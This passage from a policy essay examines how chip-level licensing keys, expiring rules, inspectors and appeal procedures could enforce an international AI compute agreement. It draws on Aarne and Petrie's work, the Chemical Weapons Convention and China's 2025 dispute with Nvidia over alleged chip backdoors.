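The United States and China would also object to three of five, because the other three holders could approve a licence without them. To block a licence, a country must control n − k + 1 keys, which here is three, and five keys are too few for both countries to have three. Each could instead hold two of the five keys, with four signatures required. Either could then block a licence, and the fifth key, held by a third country, would serve as a spare if one of theirs were lost. The chance of an accidental deadlock would be 2.3%, much lower than with two of two, but either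 government could still block every licence by refusing to sign.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) would use different signature requirements for different decisions. Every member of a small group of major states would have to sign a change to the rules that chips enforce, so none of them could impose a new restriction alone. For an ordinary operating licence, one signature from any of those states could be enough. Somebody's chips would then be disabled only if every state refused to sign, which protects owners from abuse but also lets a single careless or friendly government keep a violator's chips running. With five keys and the 5% risk above, the chance of wrongful approval would be 23%.

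### Stolen keys and departing governments

A thief who obtained enough private keys could issue unlimited licences, and replacing those keys might be impossible. Petrie's off-switch stores the enforcer's public key permanently in the chip's circuits so that nobody can change it, which also means the enforcer cannot make those chips reject a stolen key. Petrie would limit the damage by using different keys for different batches of chips. If an enforcer divided five million chips into 50 equal batches, a thief with one batch's key could unlock 100,000 chips, which is still enough for a very large training run.

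The firmware version handles key theft better because the manufacturer can replace the enforcer's public key in an update. But the manufacturer signs updates with its own key, and anyone who stole that key could remove the licensing system. A treaty that shared the licensing keys among five governments would therefore also have to protect the manufacturer's key.

Losing the licensing keys can be as bad as having them stolen, because if every copy were destroyed, the chips would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup is another copy that could be stolen. Quantum computers might also break the signatures one day, so Petrie would include some blocks that use no cryptography. Each of these blocks stores 10,000 secret bits that the enforcer also knows, and a licence must supply 50 of them, chosen at random.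 After about 100 licences, someone who had recorded them all would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 needed for the next licence. At one guess per second, trying all 2²⁵ combinations would take about a year.

A government that left the agreement could do more damage by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rules built into chips expire after, say, three months, so that everyone has to install the latest version. If the holders could not agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones, so no single government could shut everything down. This does not work with only two governments, because a majority would require both. Under an agreement like the MIRI draft, where only the United States and China vote, either could let the other's chips expire.

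Letting either government extend the rules alone would fix this problem but allow a different kind of cheating. After both governments signed stricter rules, one could secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. Attestation could show which version a chip was running, unless the government claimed that the chips had been lost in transit. A treaty should therefore specify whether a government's signature still counts after it leaves and how long its existing licences last.

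### China's questions to Nvidia

Remote disabling would give whoever controlled the keys leverage over every country that depended on the chips. The US government could threaten to withhold licences during a trade dispute or a war over Taiwan, even if it had found no violation of an AI agreement. Chinese officials have already objected to lesser measures.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in its H20, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown, and mentioned calls by US lawmakers for tracking in exported chips. In the quoted statement, the regulator did not name the experts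 or describe any test that had found a backdoor.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied it a few days later. "There are no back doors in Nvidia chips. No kill switches. No spyware," he wrote (quoted in Thubron, *Nvidia says no backdoors, kill switches, or spyware in its chips*). He also argued that Nvidia should never add them, because hackers would find them. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake (Hürriyet Daily News, *Nvidia says its AI chips have no ‘kill switches and backdoors'*).

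The accusation came with little evidence, and Nvidia's denial is not independent evidence against it. Both sides may also have been describing the same hardware. If Petrie is right about the H100's security features, Nvidia could add a licensing system to the chip with a signed update, even though it has no kill switch today. A Chinese buyer might reasonably worry about this, since US law could require Nvidia to make the update.

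Reber's argument about hackers also applies to an openly agreed off-switch, because the keys would be worth stealing. His car comparison applies less well, because the buyer of a treaty-controlled chip would know about the switch and the buyer's government might hold one of the keys. The dispute hasn't put off every Chinese buyer. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that some Chinese bodies under US sanctions had asked for Nvidia's chips by name or by specification, although Chinese regulators still had concerns about the chips.

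Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could build its own security processor for the same chip. The chip would lock unless the two processors' outputs always matched. A processor with a secret flaw could not approve anything by itself, but either processor could still lock the chip by producing a different output. The two processors would also need a tamper-proof enclosure that both blocs trusted, perhaps one enclosure inside another.

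Their report also gives a reason to leave enforcement out of the chips. They model two powers that can keep an agreement or race to dominate AI. Cooperation has a value of 1, winning the race has a value of W, the race has a chance c of ending in catastrophe for both, and the first to defect has a chance p of winning if there is no catastrophe. Neither side gains by defecting as long as

W × (1 − c) × p < 1

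With W = 1.5 and c = 10%, the agreement is stable if p is below 74%. A power that had secretly unlocked its own chips could refuse to sign licences for its rival's, which might raise p to 90%. The left side would then be about 1.2, and defecting would be the better choice. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement that only verified compliance would probably be more stable, because the honest side could respond at once with chips that still worked. The model's numbers are assumptions, and with W = 2 the agreement would need p below 56%. But the comparison makes sense even if they are wrong, because a rival with working chips is harder to beat.

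### Inspectors and their limits

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Enforcers would then be human inspectors, who can see things that a licensing system cannot and could later reveal secrets they learned on site. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has detailed rules for inspectors, and an AI agreement could copy many of them.

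Long before a visit, the OPCW sends each member the names, nationalities and qualifications of its proposed inspectors. A member has 30 days to reject anyone on the list, and those it rejects may not inspect its territory. It can also object to an inspector later, but once it has been told of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from the team.

The right to refuse inspectors protects a country from spies, but a government can also use it to exclude the most capable inspectors. In September 2023, Iran used a similar right under its nuclear agreement to bar several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. Under an AI agreement, China could accept inspectors who count chips and reject everyone who understands training code. The agreement could limit how many inspectors each country may refuse a year and require the inspecting body to keep a large pool of specialists.

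When an inspector arrives, the data centre's staff need to know the visit is genuine. A signed digital mandate could work much like an operating licence. It would contain the inspector's photograph, the address, the dates and the checks the treaty body has authorised. Staff would verify the signature with the body's public key and look up whether the body had withdrawn the mandate. In the running case, the operator is a private company and the treaty binds only its government, so domestic law must also give the inspectors a right to enter. In the United States, a private company can refuse to admit chemical inspectors until the government obtains a search warrant.

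The chemical rules also limit what inspectors may do inside a site. The host country may check their equipment and exclude items that the OPCW has not approved. It may have its own people accompany the inspectors, as long as they don't delay the work. During a challenge inspection, it can cover sensitive equipment and log off computers, but it must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. A challenge inspection can last at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it.

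These limits help guard against spying. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspectors' work in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. An inspector in a data centre could likewise leave a device that recorded network traffic. An escort could watch for this, and the operator could search people on their way out. The rule that computers be logged off would be harder to copy. It would protect customers' data while inspectors counted chips, but it would hide the evidence if they had come to identify the training run in progress. An AI agreement would need to specify a substitute, such as recomputing part of the run in a jointly controlled facility.

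### Reasons, review and compensation

A chip that has used up its licences reports only that it needs more, so its owner can't tell whether the enforcer has found a violation, lost the request or decided to put pressure on the owner's government. An agreement should therefore require the enforcer to explain every refusal in writing, including the rule it applied, the main facts and what the owner could do to restore the licence. The enforcer could publish a summary and show secret intelligence only to a reviewer. The MIRI draft already calls for governments to give public reasons when they take Protective Actions, and a refusal that stops 10,000 chips also needs an explanation.

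Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected country hears the inspectors' preliminary findings within 24 hours of the end of the inspection. It can then comment on their report, and its comments go to the Director-General with the final version. After a challenge inspection, the Executive Council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request one. If it finds abuse, it examines whether the accuser should pay some of the costs. An AI agreement could use the same rule to discourage governments from demanding inspections of a rival's data centres just to slow the rival down.

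Companies also need a way to appeal. Under the EU AI Act, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine that the Commission imposes on a model provider. The US Entity List is a worse template for an AI regime. An interagency committee can add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to grant a company's request to be removed, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

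An appeal that takes six months would be of little use to a company whose chips had already stopped. But if the enforcer renewed all licences until the appeal was over, a violator could appeal just to finish its training run. Aarne and Petrie's "baseline ruleset" offers a compromise. A chip without current approval could still do any work in a small, poorly connected cluster, and could run models that the authorities had permanently approved. This would let a hospital keep using its existing model during an appeal without letting a developer train a new one. Aarne and Petrie warn that the ruleset would be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware.

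Compensation for a mistaken shutdown would be fairly easy to calculate. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, a data centre that lost the use of 10,000 H100s for a week would lose $3.36 million, which member governments could pay from a common fund. If the government that requested the shutdown had to pay part of the compensation itself, governments would have a further reason to check the evidence before making a request.

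Losses from leaked secrets are harder to compensate. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for disciplining staff who break its confidentiality rules, and the Director-General can waive their immunity in serious cases, but the OPCW itself is not liable. A chemical company can perhaps accept this, because inspectors usually see only part of a process. A developer whose model weights leaked could lose an asset worth billions of dollars and might never prove that an inspector took them.
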